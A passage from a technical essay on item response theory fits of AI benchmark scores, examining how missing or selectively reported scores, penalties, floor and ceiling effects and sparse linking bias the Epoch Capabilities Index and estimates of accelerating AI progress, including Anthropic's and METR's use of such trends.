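| 1 | Weaker group | −2.0 | −1.52 | −1.98 |
| 2 | Weaker group | −1.0 | −0.42 | −0.94 |
| 3 | Weaker group | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| 4 to 6 | Both groups | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 7 | Stronger group | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 8 | Stronger group | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 9 | Stronger group | 2.0 | 1.48 | 2.00 |

When the program assumes one population, the estimated distance from the easiest question to the hardest falls from 4 to 3, and the one-unit difference between questions 3 and 7 disappears. The program attributes poor results on the first three questions partly to the questions themselves, because it doesn't account for the weaker group that took them. The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.08, too small to reflect errors of half a unit. In a comparison of AI models, the same bias would make old benchmarks look too hard and new ones too easy, which would understate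 progress.

The size of the bias depends on how precise the scores are. With Middle back in the example and all slopes fixed at 1, let v be the error variance of a score in logits and τ² the variance of the population. A marginal fit with a normal population then gives

difficulty gap = 4 / (1 + v/(v + τ²))

The gap is 2.67 instead of 4 if the error variance equals the population variance, and 3.96 if it is a hundredth of the population variance. Fits to single answers, with a few dozen answers per model, are therefore more prone to this reduction than fits to benchmark averages.

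### A population that moves with release date

The remedy is to fit a separate population for each group. The table shows that the estimates in Eggen and Verhelst's simulation then had no systematic bias, with estimated group means of −0.99 and 1.10. The likelihood becomes a product of ordinary marginal likelihoods, one for each group, that share the same difficulty parameters. For AI models, the groups could be release years, or the population mean could be a smooth function of release date.

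Including release date in the population model makes the gaps ignorable if, among models released on the same date, the choice of benchmarks is unrelated to the remaining differences in ability. That holds when evaluators run whatever benchmarks are current. It fails when they run a hard, expensive new benchmark on a company's flagship model but not on the small model released the same day. The fit then treats the tested models as typical of their year and underestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Adding model size or price to the population model would help, as long as these variables explain the evaluators' choices.

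Including dates in the fit does not remove the need for links. Without Middle, a fit with a free mean for each year cannot distinguish a more able New from an easier Hard, so the distance between the pairs is again undetermined, which is the correct result for such data. The shared benchmarks must also work in the same way for old and new models. If new models had seen the answers to an old benchmark in training, the benchmark would be easier for them, and the fit would overestimate their ability.

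The shape of the date trend matters for forecasting. If the analyst assumes the population mean rises in a straight line, the fit pulls models with few or noisy scores towards that line. A plot of the estimated abilities then looks straighter than the scores justify, and a recent acceleration may look smaller than it was. Separate means for each year are safer but need more models per year. The current Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem because Epoch AI fits it without information on release dates, developers or computing power.

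*Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) covers whether an analyst of educational tests can ignore the reason answers are missing, and how to model it if not. It considers tests aimed at particular groups, adaptive tests, time limits, skipped questions and tests where test-takers choose their own tasks. This last case is the closest parallel to a developer choosing which benchmarks to report.

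*A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, by Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, distinguishes internal selection, which uses earlier performance on the test, from external selection, which uses a separately collected variable such as education level. Release date is external, so a marginal fit has to include it when it determines which benchmarks a model takes. An evaluator who gives Hard only to models that score above 80% on Easy is using internal selection. Eggen and Verhelst show that a marginal fit with one population is correct in that situation, because which scores are missing depends only on the observed scores.

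If an evaluator runs Hard only on models that score at least 80% on Easy, grouping the models by the tests they took would be a mistake. Suppose two equally able models score 79% and 81% on Easy through luck. If the analyst puts them in separate populations, the lucky points count as evidence of a difference between the groups as well as between the two models. The table must also include all of the evaluator's Easy scores. If the evaluator kept the scores below 80% private, the mask would depend on missing values.

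### Gaps that depend on the score itself

When a developer looks at a result before deciding whether to publish it, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps depends on the unseen score. That probability can't be factored out of the sum over the score's possible values, so the fitting method can't ignore the gaps. This remains true if each model's ability is estimated as a free parameter, or if the assumed distribution of abilities shifts with release date.

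Suppose a hundred models like Middle, all with ability 2, take both benchmarks. Their scores on Hard vary around a logit of −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and developers publish only the better half. The published logits then average about −1.6, equivalent to a score of 16.8% instead of 11.9%. Since all the models also have scores on Easy, the fit places Hard 3.6 units above Easy instead of 4. New scored 50% on Hard, so the fit places New at 3.6 as well, even though its score is accurate. Using a thousand linking models would shrink the error bar but leave the same error in the estimate.

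Choosing by ability and choosing by score are harder to tell apart in practice than in the formulas, because the fitted model gives each AI model only one ability, θ. If a developer knows that its AI model is unusually good at coding and mainly runs coding benchmarks, it hasn't withheld any scores. But the missing scores would still be lower than the fit predicts, so the gaps depend on the unseen scores even after accounting for θ. Adding a second ability for coding could make such gaps ignorable, but withheld results require a model of the decision to publish.

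### What a penalty does

Some programs with free abilities also penalise large parameter values to stabilise the fit. The penalty acts as a weak version of the common-population assumption. For example, adding 0.1 times the square of each ability to the squared errors gives the same estimates as assuming that abilities come from a normal population whose variance is ten times the error variance of a score.

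The effect is easy to calculate for Old, Middle and New. The slopes stay at 1, the fit minimises squared errors in logits, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of all squared abilities and difficulties, measured from the centre of the scale. By symmetry, the abilities are −t, 0 and t, and the difficulties are −d and d. Half of the quantity to minimise is

(d − t)² + (2 − d)² + 0.1(t² + d²)

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = d/1.1. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to d, and setting that to zero too, gives d = 2/(2.1 − 1/1.1), or about 1.68. The difficulty gap, 2d, is therefore about 3.36 instead of 4. The ability gap, 2t, is about 3.05, so progress from Old to New shrinks by almost a quarter.

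This is hard to see in the predicted scores. The fit predicts 84.3% for Middle on Easy, where the observed score is 88.1%, and the other predictions are also within four points. The gap between Old and New shrinks more than the gap between the benchmarks because Old and New each have only one score to counter the pull. If Middle is removed, nothing counters it, and both gaps become zero, as they did with a common population.

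This example has only four observations, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a real matrix, but adding models alone would not remove the effect. With a hundred copies of each of the three models, the difficulty gap rises only to about 3.7 and the ability gap to 3.3, because every new model adds a penalty term. The shrinkage fades when each model has many scores and each benchmark has many models. The weight of a given penalty also depends on how the program measures errors. If it uses errors in the scores themselves, which are numerically much smaller than errors in logits, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the difficulty gap in this example to about 0.9.

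Refitting with a smaller penalty is the practical check. In the logit version of the example, lowering the penalty to 0.01 brings the gaps back to 3.92 and 3.88. If the estimated rate of progress in a real table changes this much, the table lacks the links to support the estimate.

### Two fits of the Epoch data

Both published versions of the Epoch scale estimate each model's ability separately, without assuming that abilities come from a common normal distribution. They differ in how they treat noise and poorly determined parameters.

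Ho and colleagues minimised the squared differences between observed and predicted scores, with a penalty of strength 0.1. They started the search with all abilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. Because they fit scores rather than logits, the penalty could matter more than in the main calculation above. But their average model has seven scores, and their slopes can rise to keep the predicted scores the same when the scale contracts. Neither toy result therefore shows how large the effect is in their data.

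Ho and colleagues suspect the opposite error for the newest benchmarks, where they think the fit somewhat overestimates difficulty. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero. The penalty, however, pulls extreme difficulties back towards the centre, and it is unclear which effect is larger for any given benchmark.

Their error bars are another weak point when few scores link the new models and benchmarks to the rest of the table. Each error bar came from moving one model's ability, or one benchmark's difficulty, until the fitting error grew by 5%. This shows how tightly the scores constrain that one value. But if all the new models and benchmarks moved up together, only the linking scores would fit worse, and moving one value at a time cannot show that uncertainty.

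The current index uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a probability distribution for every parameter. Epoch AI assigns each ability and difficulty a flat prior, so every value between −50 and 50 on the internal scale is equally plausible before fitting. Flat priors don't pull models towards a common mean. If the table were divided into two unconnected parts, the distance between them would have a very wide interval, whereas a penalised fit would give a single number. The intervals also account for correlations between parameters, which Epoch AI found to be strong among abilities, difficulties and slopes.

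The index also treats noise differently. Epoch AI assumes that a score follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, after moving scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards to 0.001 or 0.999. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise decreases towards the floor and ceiling:

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 10% and 2.8 points at 2%. Plain least squares gives a three-point error the same weight at every score. In the beta version, three points is a small deviation at 50% and a sizeable one at 2%, so low scores have more influence. This is useful for linking, because older models usually score low on hard new benchmarks, but a few lucky guesses or a faulty scorer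 near the floor can also distort the fit more.

The current index still uses common populations for the properties of benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that the slopes come from a lognormal distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data, and it treats the benchmarks' noise levels in much the same way. A benchmark's slope depends largely on its own scores if it has many, and is close to the typical slope if it has few. In the example, the four scores are consistent with a slope of either 1 or 0.5 for Hard. A common distribution of slopes centred on 1 would favor a slope of 1, which puts New at 4 rather than 6. Assuming a common distribution is reasonable if new benchmarks resemble old ones. If long, mixed sets of tasks have made recent benchmarks systematically less steep, the assumption would place the newest models too low, for much the same reason that assuming one population of students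 made the hard questions look too easy.

### Simulations with three kinds of mask

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* compares fitting methods under masks labelled MCAR, MAR and MNAR. It repeats each setting 50 times, using simulated tables of 1,000 models and 1,000 questions with abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution. The paper's own algorithm, cBMM, and two general optimisers, L-BFGS-B and Manopt, treat abilities as free parameters. The package mirt uses marginal estimation with one normal population, and py-irt uses an approximate Bayesian method.

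| Mask | How the simulation removed answers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR | At random, at rates from 0 to 80% | All methods except py-irt had similar errors, which grew with the missing rate |
| MAR | More often in later rows and columns | Much the same as under MCAR |
| MNAR | All wrong answers to randomly chosen questions | mirt returned no estimates, while cBMM kept its accuracy and was the fastest |

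The paper measured how well each method recovered the order of abilities and slopes, the easiness of the questions, and the probabilities of a right answer. py-irt was worse on nearly all of these measures under MCAR. The paper shows the errors as box plots, without numerical values.

The MAR mask could not have revealed the bias that comes from assuming all models belong to one population. The chance that a cell was missing rose with the average of its row and column positions. At an overall missing rate of 50%, it would run from about 27% in the first row and column to 73% in the last. But the simulation assigned abilities and difficulties at random, so models in late rows did not tend to be stronger than models in early rows. The mask was therefore unrelated to any score, observed or not, and mirt's assumption of one population was correct. The mask's gaps were also densest in one corner,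 whereas a score table ordered by date has two empty corners, because its gaps depend on the difference between the row and column positions.

The MNAR mask is severe in a different way, because a random draw for each question decided whether to delete all its wrong answers. An affected question kept only right answers, which show that it is not very hard but contain no information about its slope. The paper attributes mirt's failure to numerical problems caused by complex patterns of gaps. It names nearly constant answers as one source of such problems elsewhere, and this mask produces constant answers by design. The paper also reports that mirt failed on four of six real benchmark suites, so selective gaps are not the only cause.

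cBMM's good result under this mask needs some caution. For a question with only right answers, the likelihood keeps improving as the question becomes easier, so the final estimate probably depends on where the algorithm starts and when it stops. The mask may resemble a system that records nothing when a model refuses or fails. It does not resemble evaluators who run hard benchmarks mainly on recent models, since they leave out right and wrong answers alike. A simulation of that practice would need abilities that rise with release date, difficulties that rise with benchmark date, and a mask that depends on the gap between the two dates.

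## Estimating how the gaps distort difficulties and ability trends

An analyst who knows which scores are missing can often work out the direction and rough size of the errors in the estimates. A benchmark with only near-zero scores tends to get a difficulty estimate that is too high, while a benchmark missing its lowest scores can get one that is too low. Either error carries over to every model whose position on the scale depends on that benchmark.

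### Benchmarks with scores only near the floor

The logit of an expected score is a(θ − b), where a is the benchmark's slope, θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty. A single low score therefore determines only this product. If a model of ability 2 scores 1.8%, the logit is about −4, so the difficulty is 4 if the slope is 2, 6 if the slope is 1, and 10 if the slope is 0.5. A second weak model ought to separate these possibilities, since scores fall faster with declining ability on a steep benchmark. The table gives the expected number of right answers out of 100 questions.

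| Slope | Difficulty | Model of ability 1 | Model of ability 2 | Model of ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The weakest model will usually get zero or one question right in all three cases, so its score hardly helps to tell them apart. A trend line that starts at ability 2 has to climb two, four or eight units to reach 50%, so the forecast time to get there can be wrong by a factor of four. The score of one model of ability 4 would show which case is correct.

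Scores of exactly zero make the distortion worse. If a model's true rate is 1.8% and the benchmark has 50 questions, the model has a 40% chance of getting none right. When that zero is the benchmark's only score, the fit keeps improving as the estimated difficulty rises, so only a penalty, a prior or a rule for adjusting zeros can keep the estimate finite. The model has a 37% chance of getting one right, which makes the estimate almost correct. If it gets two or more right, the benchmark looks too easy. The typical estimate is therefore about right, but the average is too high because the upward errors have no limit.

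Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. But flatness alone only makes the estimate imprecise. For the fit to overestimate difficulty systematically, low scores must also rise more slowly with ability than the formula predicts.

Epoch AI's published scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, allow a rough test when paired with each model's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the 22 models released before September 2024 scored above 10%. A straight line fitted to the logits of their scores has a slope of 0.13 per index point and reaches 50% at an index value of 149. Averaging the scores of the six strongest and the five weakest models before taking logits lowers that value to 146. Later models reached 50% at about 138.

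In this case, Ho and colleagues are right about the direction, and the error is 8 to 11 index points. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a forecast would have put the date when models reach 50% seven to nine months too late. The error arises because the slope looks too shallow near the floor. Llama 3.1-8B, at index 116, scored 3%, while the first GPT-4, at 126, scored 1%. Perhaps a few easy questions keep weak models off zero. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the score rose from 7% to 87%, a slope of 0.22.

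A shallow slope also exaggerates the distances between strong models. With the early slope and difficulty, GPT-5's 87% would correspond to an index value of 163. In a real fit, scores on other benchmarks would correct most of this exaggeration, unless the other new benchmarks also have only low scores.

This test covers one benchmark, uses scores rounded to whole percentages, and takes its index values from a fit that already included the later results. Anyone with the full table of scores can repeat it on other benchmarks by hiding every score above 10%, refitting, and comparing the estimated difficulties with those from all the data.

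### Dropping low and high scores

Some analysts remove scores near 0% and 100% because they carry little information. Developers who leave poor results out of their reports have a similar effect on the table of scores. Suppose a model's true rate on a 50-question benchmark is 3%, and only scores above 5% enter the table. The model then needs at least three right answers, which it gets 19% of the time. When it does, its score averages 6.9%, which is 0.87 logits above its true rate.

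| True rate | Chance of entering the table | Average score if it enters | Upward shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 1.89 |
| 3% | 19% | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 89% | 10.8% | 0.09 |

With a slope of 1, the fit underestimates this benchmark's difficulty by 0.87 units if the model's scores on other benchmarks determine its estimated ability. If other models' scores determine the benchmark's estimated difficulty, the fit instead overestimates the model's ability by the same amount.

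These results assume that the analyst knows the slope. If the analyst has to estimate it from the same scores, the effect on difficulty can reverse. Models with true rates of 1% and 10% are 2.4 logits apart, but only 0.6 apart in the filtered scores, so the slope appears to be a quarter of its true value. Extrapolating from this shallower slope places the benchmark's difficulty 8.4 units above the stronger model's ability, although the true distance is 2.2. A filter on low scores therefore makes a benchmark look too easy if it has enough high scores to determine the slope, but can make it look much too hard if it doesn't.

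The ceiling has the same effect with the signs reversed. If a table keeps only scores below 95%, a model with a true rate of 97% on 50 questions has recorded scores that average 93.1%. The benchmark then looks 0.87 units too hard, or the model 0.87 units too weak. If an analyst trims both ends, the two errors add up. For example, a linking model that is 3.48 units above an easy benchmark and 3.48 units below a hard one has true rates of 97% and 3%. The benchmarks are 6.95 units apart, but the trimmed scores put them 5.21 units apart, which is a quarter less.

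The scale also shrinks when a benchmark's lowest and highest expected scores differ from 0% and 100%, even if nobody removes a score. A model four units below a four-option multiple-choice benchmark knows 1.8% of the answers and guesses the rest, so it scores 26.3%. Without an allowance for guessing, the formula places the model only one unit below the benchmark. If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, a model four units above the benchmark scores 93.3%, and the formula places it only 2.6 units above. The formula therefore overestimates old models and underestimates new ones, and both errors understate progress.

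Epoch AI's rescaling, described earlier, removes this bias if the assumed floor and ceiling are correct. It can't remove the luck in guessing. On 100 four-option questions, guessing averages 25% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, or 5.8 points after rescaling. A model that guesses every answer can easily score 6% after rescaling, and negative scores are about as likely. If the analyst discards the negative scores or sets them to zero, the average is too high again.

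### From a linking score to the trend

Errors in difficulty matter for forecasting because they change the estimated ability gap between old and new models. Suppose Middle, the only link between Easy and Hard in the earlier example, is reported to score 20% on Hard instead of 11.9%, because of better prompting, a larger computing budget or a lucky run. The logit of 20% is −1.39, so Hard's estimated difficulty falls from 4 to 3.39. New scored 50% on Hard, so its estimated ability equals Hard's difficulty and falls by the same amount. The estimated gap between Old and New shrinks from 4 to 3.39, although the scores of both models are correct.

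If Old and New came out four years apart, the estimated rate of progress drops from 1 unit a year to 0.85. A forecaster might want to know when a model will reach 88.1% on Hard, which takes two more units of ability. The error does not change this remaining distance, since both New and the target sit at fixed distances from Hard, but the lower rate moves the forecast from 2 years to almost 2.4.

Ordinary sampling error is already considerable when only one model links the benchmarks. For a score p on n questions, the variance of the logit is about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). If both benchmarks have 100 questions, Middle's two scores give the link a standard error of 0.44. Including the errors in Old's and New's own scores raises the total to 0.52, on a gap of 4. With ten models like Middle, the total falls to 0.31, most of it from Old's and New's scores.

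The effect on a fitted trend also depends on when the bad link occurs. Suppose models are spread evenly over T years, and an error e in one link shifts every model after a fraction f of that period. A straight line through the estimates then has a slope error of

6f(1 − f)e/T

A shift of −0.61 halfway through a four-year series lowers the slope by 0.23 units a year, while the same shift a tenth of the way through lowers it by only 0.08. Regression programs usually treat the errors in the ability estimates as independent. A faulty link shifts the estimates for all later models together, so the interval these programs report for the slope is too narrow.

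### How errors add up over generations

Most old models share no benchmark with the newest ones, so the scale connects them through a chain. One set of models links the first benchmarks to the second, another links the second to the third, and so on. How errors build up along the chain depends on whether they are random.

With five links like Middle, each with a standard error of 0.44, the variances add, so the total standard error is 0.44 × √5, or 0.98, while the distance grows to 20 units. The position of the newest models relative to the oldest is more uncertain than with one link, but the average rate of progress is more precise, with an error of 5% instead of 11%. This helps only a forecaster who uses the whole series. Someone who fits just the last year or two relies on one or two links and doesn't benefit from this averaging.

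Errors in the same direction don't average out. If every link is underestimated by 0.61 of its 4 units, the estimated rate of progress is 15% too low however long the chain is. If only the early links are underestimated by 0.61, steady progress appears to speed up from 3.39 to 4 units per generation, a false increase of 18%. This can easily happen when early results come mostly from developers' reports and later ones from independent runs.

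When the fit also estimates slopes, the errors multiply. The fit estimates a new benchmark's slope by comparing the shared models' distances in ability with their distances in score. If it underestimates the distances in ability by 10%, the slope comes out too steep, and all the ability distances it measures on that benchmark are 10% too short. The shortened unit carries over to the next benchmark. After five links with the same error, a unit has shrunk to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its original size, and constant progress looks like a marked slowdown. Slopes that are too shallow, like the early one for OTIS Mock AIME, would make constant progress look like an acceleration.

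Epoch AI's intervals widen as scores move away from those of the index's two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In an Epoch AI trend table that runs to the summer of 2026, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (score 149.6), 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 (162.5), and 9.3 points for the first GPT-4 (126.2). Sparse links and a shortage of benchmarks hard enough for the newest models probably explain part of this widening.

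### Missing scores in a weak skill

A single ability value describes a model's average performance on whichever benchmarks it took. Suppose a new model has an overall ability of 4, but performs like a model of 4.5 on coding and 3.5 on images. The fit places it at 4 if evaluators run equal numbers of coding and image benchmarks, but at 4.5 if the developer publishes only coding results. Its predecessor had an overall ability of 3 and the same mix of strengths, and evaluators tested it on every benchmark. With only coding results for the new model, progress appears to be 1.5 units when it was 1.

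If the developer had reported only coding results for both models, the two errors would have cancelled and the estimated progress would have been correct. A stable preference for certain benchmarks mostly distorts the comparison between companies. A change in that preference distorts the estimated trend, for instance when a company stops reporting image benchmarks as it specialises in coding.

Estimated benchmark difficulties shift as well. If only models with the extra half unit in coding take a new coding benchmark, the fit underestimates its difficulty by half a unit. A model without that specialisation will then look weaker than it is if it takes the benchmark later.

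The Claude models' strong coding scores and weaker image scores are signs of such specialisation. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern, and Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. They cite Greg Burnham's analysis, which found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

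The distortion is probably modest for a model with a dozen varied scores, because one number per model captures most of the pattern. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variance in scores. The distortion may be larger for a model with only four scores, all from one field. If a table includes many such models, the trend in that field can be mistaken for a trend in general ability.

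### The 2024 breakpoint and false alarms

An acceleration in progress is harder to establish than the average rate. Ho and colleagues estimated the overall rate of 0.55 units a year by fitting a single line to the models that were the best at their release. They also fitted two connected lines without fixing in advance where they met, and the break came in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 afterwards.

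The ratio is 1.95, just under the chosen threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Including the sparse data from before 2023 gives a ratio of about 1.7 and a break in mid-2024.

The team tested the reliability of this method on artificial data. In an example run, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030, and 30 benchmarks become harder at the same rate as the models improve. The rate of progress doubles in 2027. The simulation runs each model on a randomly chosen 25% of the benchmarks and drops all scores below 5% or above 95%. The team refitted the scale, drew the two lines through the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected when the second slope was steep enough relative to the first.

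At a moderate noise level, with all models speeding up, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling. Detection took 4.1 times as long when the noise rose from half the baseline to four times it. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. As printed, the formula adds random variation only to models released before the break. If the program did the same, detection was easier than it would be with real models.

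The false alarms are the more important result. The method reported an acceleration in data that had none 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and series length. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6. That would raise a 20% prior probability to at most about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases that deserve a closer look, and only in combination with other evidence.

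The real false-alarm rate may well be higher, because the gaps in the simulated mask are very different from those in a real table. Before the filter, a simulated model from 2021 is as likely to be scored on a benchmark from 2029 as on one from 2021. Any two simulated benchmarks share about 37 of the 600 models, even if they come from opposite ends of the decade. In practice, evaluators seldom test old models on new benchmarks, and many pairs of real benchmarks share fewer than five models.

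The filter removes some scores from the corners of the simulated table, since the weakest models score below 5% on the hardest benchmarks. But the curve, rather than evaluators' habits, determines how wide a band of scores remains. With slopes of 1, progress of 0.55 units a year and benchmarks that start half a unit above the models, a benchmark can be more than four years newer than a model before the expected score falls below 5%. Scores that span such long gaps connect the scale much more firmly than those in a table where people run current models on current benchmarks. The simulation also has no selective reporting and no specialised models. A date-ordered table with few links could contain sudden shifts between generations, and a method that looks for a bend would often misidentify one as an acceleration.

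### What the index shows now

Epoch AI later found nearly the same break with more data: the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI points out that METR's measure of task length also began growing faster in 2024, though by 40% rather than 90%, and in October rather than April. Because METR's measure doesn't depend on the same table of scores, linking errors alone are less likely to have produced the break. They may still have contributed, since the two speedups differ in size.

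The earlier slope is the less reliable of the two. To measure it, Epoch AI extended the series back to December 2021, but it advises caution with any value from before 2023. At 8 points a year, the gain over the 28 months of the earlier period is about 19 points. If the series should have started five points lower, which is within the range of error for models of that age, the earlier rate would be 10 points a year and the ratio would be 1.5. Filters and selective reporting that removed the oldest models' lowest scores would make the starting value too high.

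In its more recent trend analysis, Epoch AI separates reasoning models from other models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. However, the non-reasoning series runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two series overlap by only five months. The difference in rates therefore combines the effect of reasoning with anything else that changed over those years.

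Rates of ability gain are especially easy to distort when measured over short periods. The table compares ability gains in two editions of the index, both of which fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| | Earlier edition, 147 models | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, June 2024 to April 2025 | 17 points a year | 21 points a year |
| o3 to GPT-5, April to August 2025 | 19 points a year | 10 points a year |

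The earlier edition showed steady progress, but the later one showed progress halving. OpenAI's o3 did not change between the two editions. The editions use different data and treat a model's reasoning settings differently, and a shift of less than three points was enough to reverse the result.

Globaia's *The Acceleration* puts the frontier at 174 in November 2026, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Growth of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 in June would give about 168. The six-point excess is larger than the usual error for a recent model, but it is based on values from two editions, and the newest model generally has the fewest suitable benchmarks.

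### The index in risk decisions

Anthropic uses its own version of the index to judge whether AI development is speeding up dangerously. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined its data with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets share few models and benchmarks, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

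Anthropic fits one line to the ability estimates before a chosen model and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. It uses this calculation for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. One threat in the policy is a feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI development.

| Break at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
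|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 points a year | 29.6 points a year | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope barely depends on the choice of break, but the later one more than doubles when the line starts at Opus 4.6. That line covers only about two months, so an error of three points in the position of Mythos Preview would change the line's slope by 18 points a year, and the ratio of the two slopes could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.4.

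Errors of that size are plausible, because most of the benchmarks lay below the model's level. Going from 98% to 99%, near the ceiling, adds 0.7 logits, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Undetected faulty questions would therefore make Mythos Preview look too weak and the acceleration too small. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a possible error in the other direction, since Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. It also mentions an attempt to convert the Mythos Preview value to the public scale through a single Claude Opus model. Any error in that model's position on either scale would carry over in full to the result, as it does with Middle.

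Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards, but attributed this to advances by human researchers, not AI. The index's ability estimates cannot confirm or rule out that explanation, because they contain no information about who or what produced the gains.

METR returned to the issue in November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia, the pace rose from about 15 index points a year to about 29. If five of those 29 points came from an error in linking older and newer benchmarks, the true ratio would be about 1.6.

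The acceleration ratio also depends on which models are in the table. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. Public tables don't include these models. Adding other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR gives two possible explanations. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since caught up, 1.4 is more accurate. If competitors' earlier models were more closely tuned to these benchmarks, their estimated abilities are too high, and 1.4 understates the acceleration.

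METR also draws on interviews and other internal evidence, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It warns that the index, which measures tasks that are easy to check, could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The choice between these figures has practical consequences. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research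 but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a separate analysis of where Anthropic stands against the policy. Outsiders would need to know which models link the older benchmarks to the newer ones to check either view, and most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal.

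## Running new evaluations that connect old and new models

Many errors in an ability trend arise because too few scores connect one generation of models to the next. An analyst who can run evaluations can fill in some of the missing scores, replacing assumptions with evidence. Budgets rarely cover more than a small part of the missing scores, so the analyst has to choose which runs to do. The analyst finds where the link between generations is weakest, lists the runs that are still possible, ranks them by how much each would reduce the uncertainty in the trend, and carries out the best ones under one fixed setup.

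### The information in a score

For one right-or-wrong question, the information about the distance between a model's ability and the question's difficulty is

information = a²p(1 − p)

where a is the slope and p is the chance of a right answer. Near the model's current level, ability raises that chance at a rate of a·p(1 − p) per unit, and the random variance of the answer is p(1 − p). The information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second. It adds up over questions, and one divided by the total is the lowest error variance that an unbiased estimate can have.

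With a slope of 1, the information per question peaks at 0.25, when the expected score is 50%. Running Old on Hard gives only about 0.018, because the expected score is 1.8%. A second model of ability 2 would score about 88.1% on Easy and 11.9% on Hard. Each of those runs would give about 0.105 per question, six times as much as running Old on Hard.

Guessing makes low scores even less useful. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) gives the formula for questions with a guessing floor c and a ceiling d:

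information = a²(p − c)²(d − p)² / ((d − c)²p(1 − p))

If Hard were a four-option multiple-choice test, the information per question would fall from 0.018 to 0.0009 for Old and from 0.105 to 0.028 for a model of ability 2.

### Finding weak links and possible runs

Counts of shared models show roughly where the links are weak. To locate the weak links more exactly, the analyst can group the models by half-year of release and use the fit to calculate the standard error of the difference in average ability between neighbouring groups. An unusually large standard error marks a gap where new runs could help.

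Evaluators should run current closed models on the newest benchmarks before providers withdraw the models. To repair an older link, the analyst can use any model of suitable ability, not just the leading models of that time. A small open model released recently may be about as capable as a much larger one from a few years ago. It's safer to use several model families, since a small model may have an unusual mix of strengths.

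Recent models may also have seen the questions of old benchmarks in training. Running older models on newer benchmarks avoids this problem, because a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. Private benchmarks help too. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on PortBench, a software benchmark it built and has not published. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the earlier Opus 4.6. Contamination may explain the gap, but the benchmarks also differ in content.

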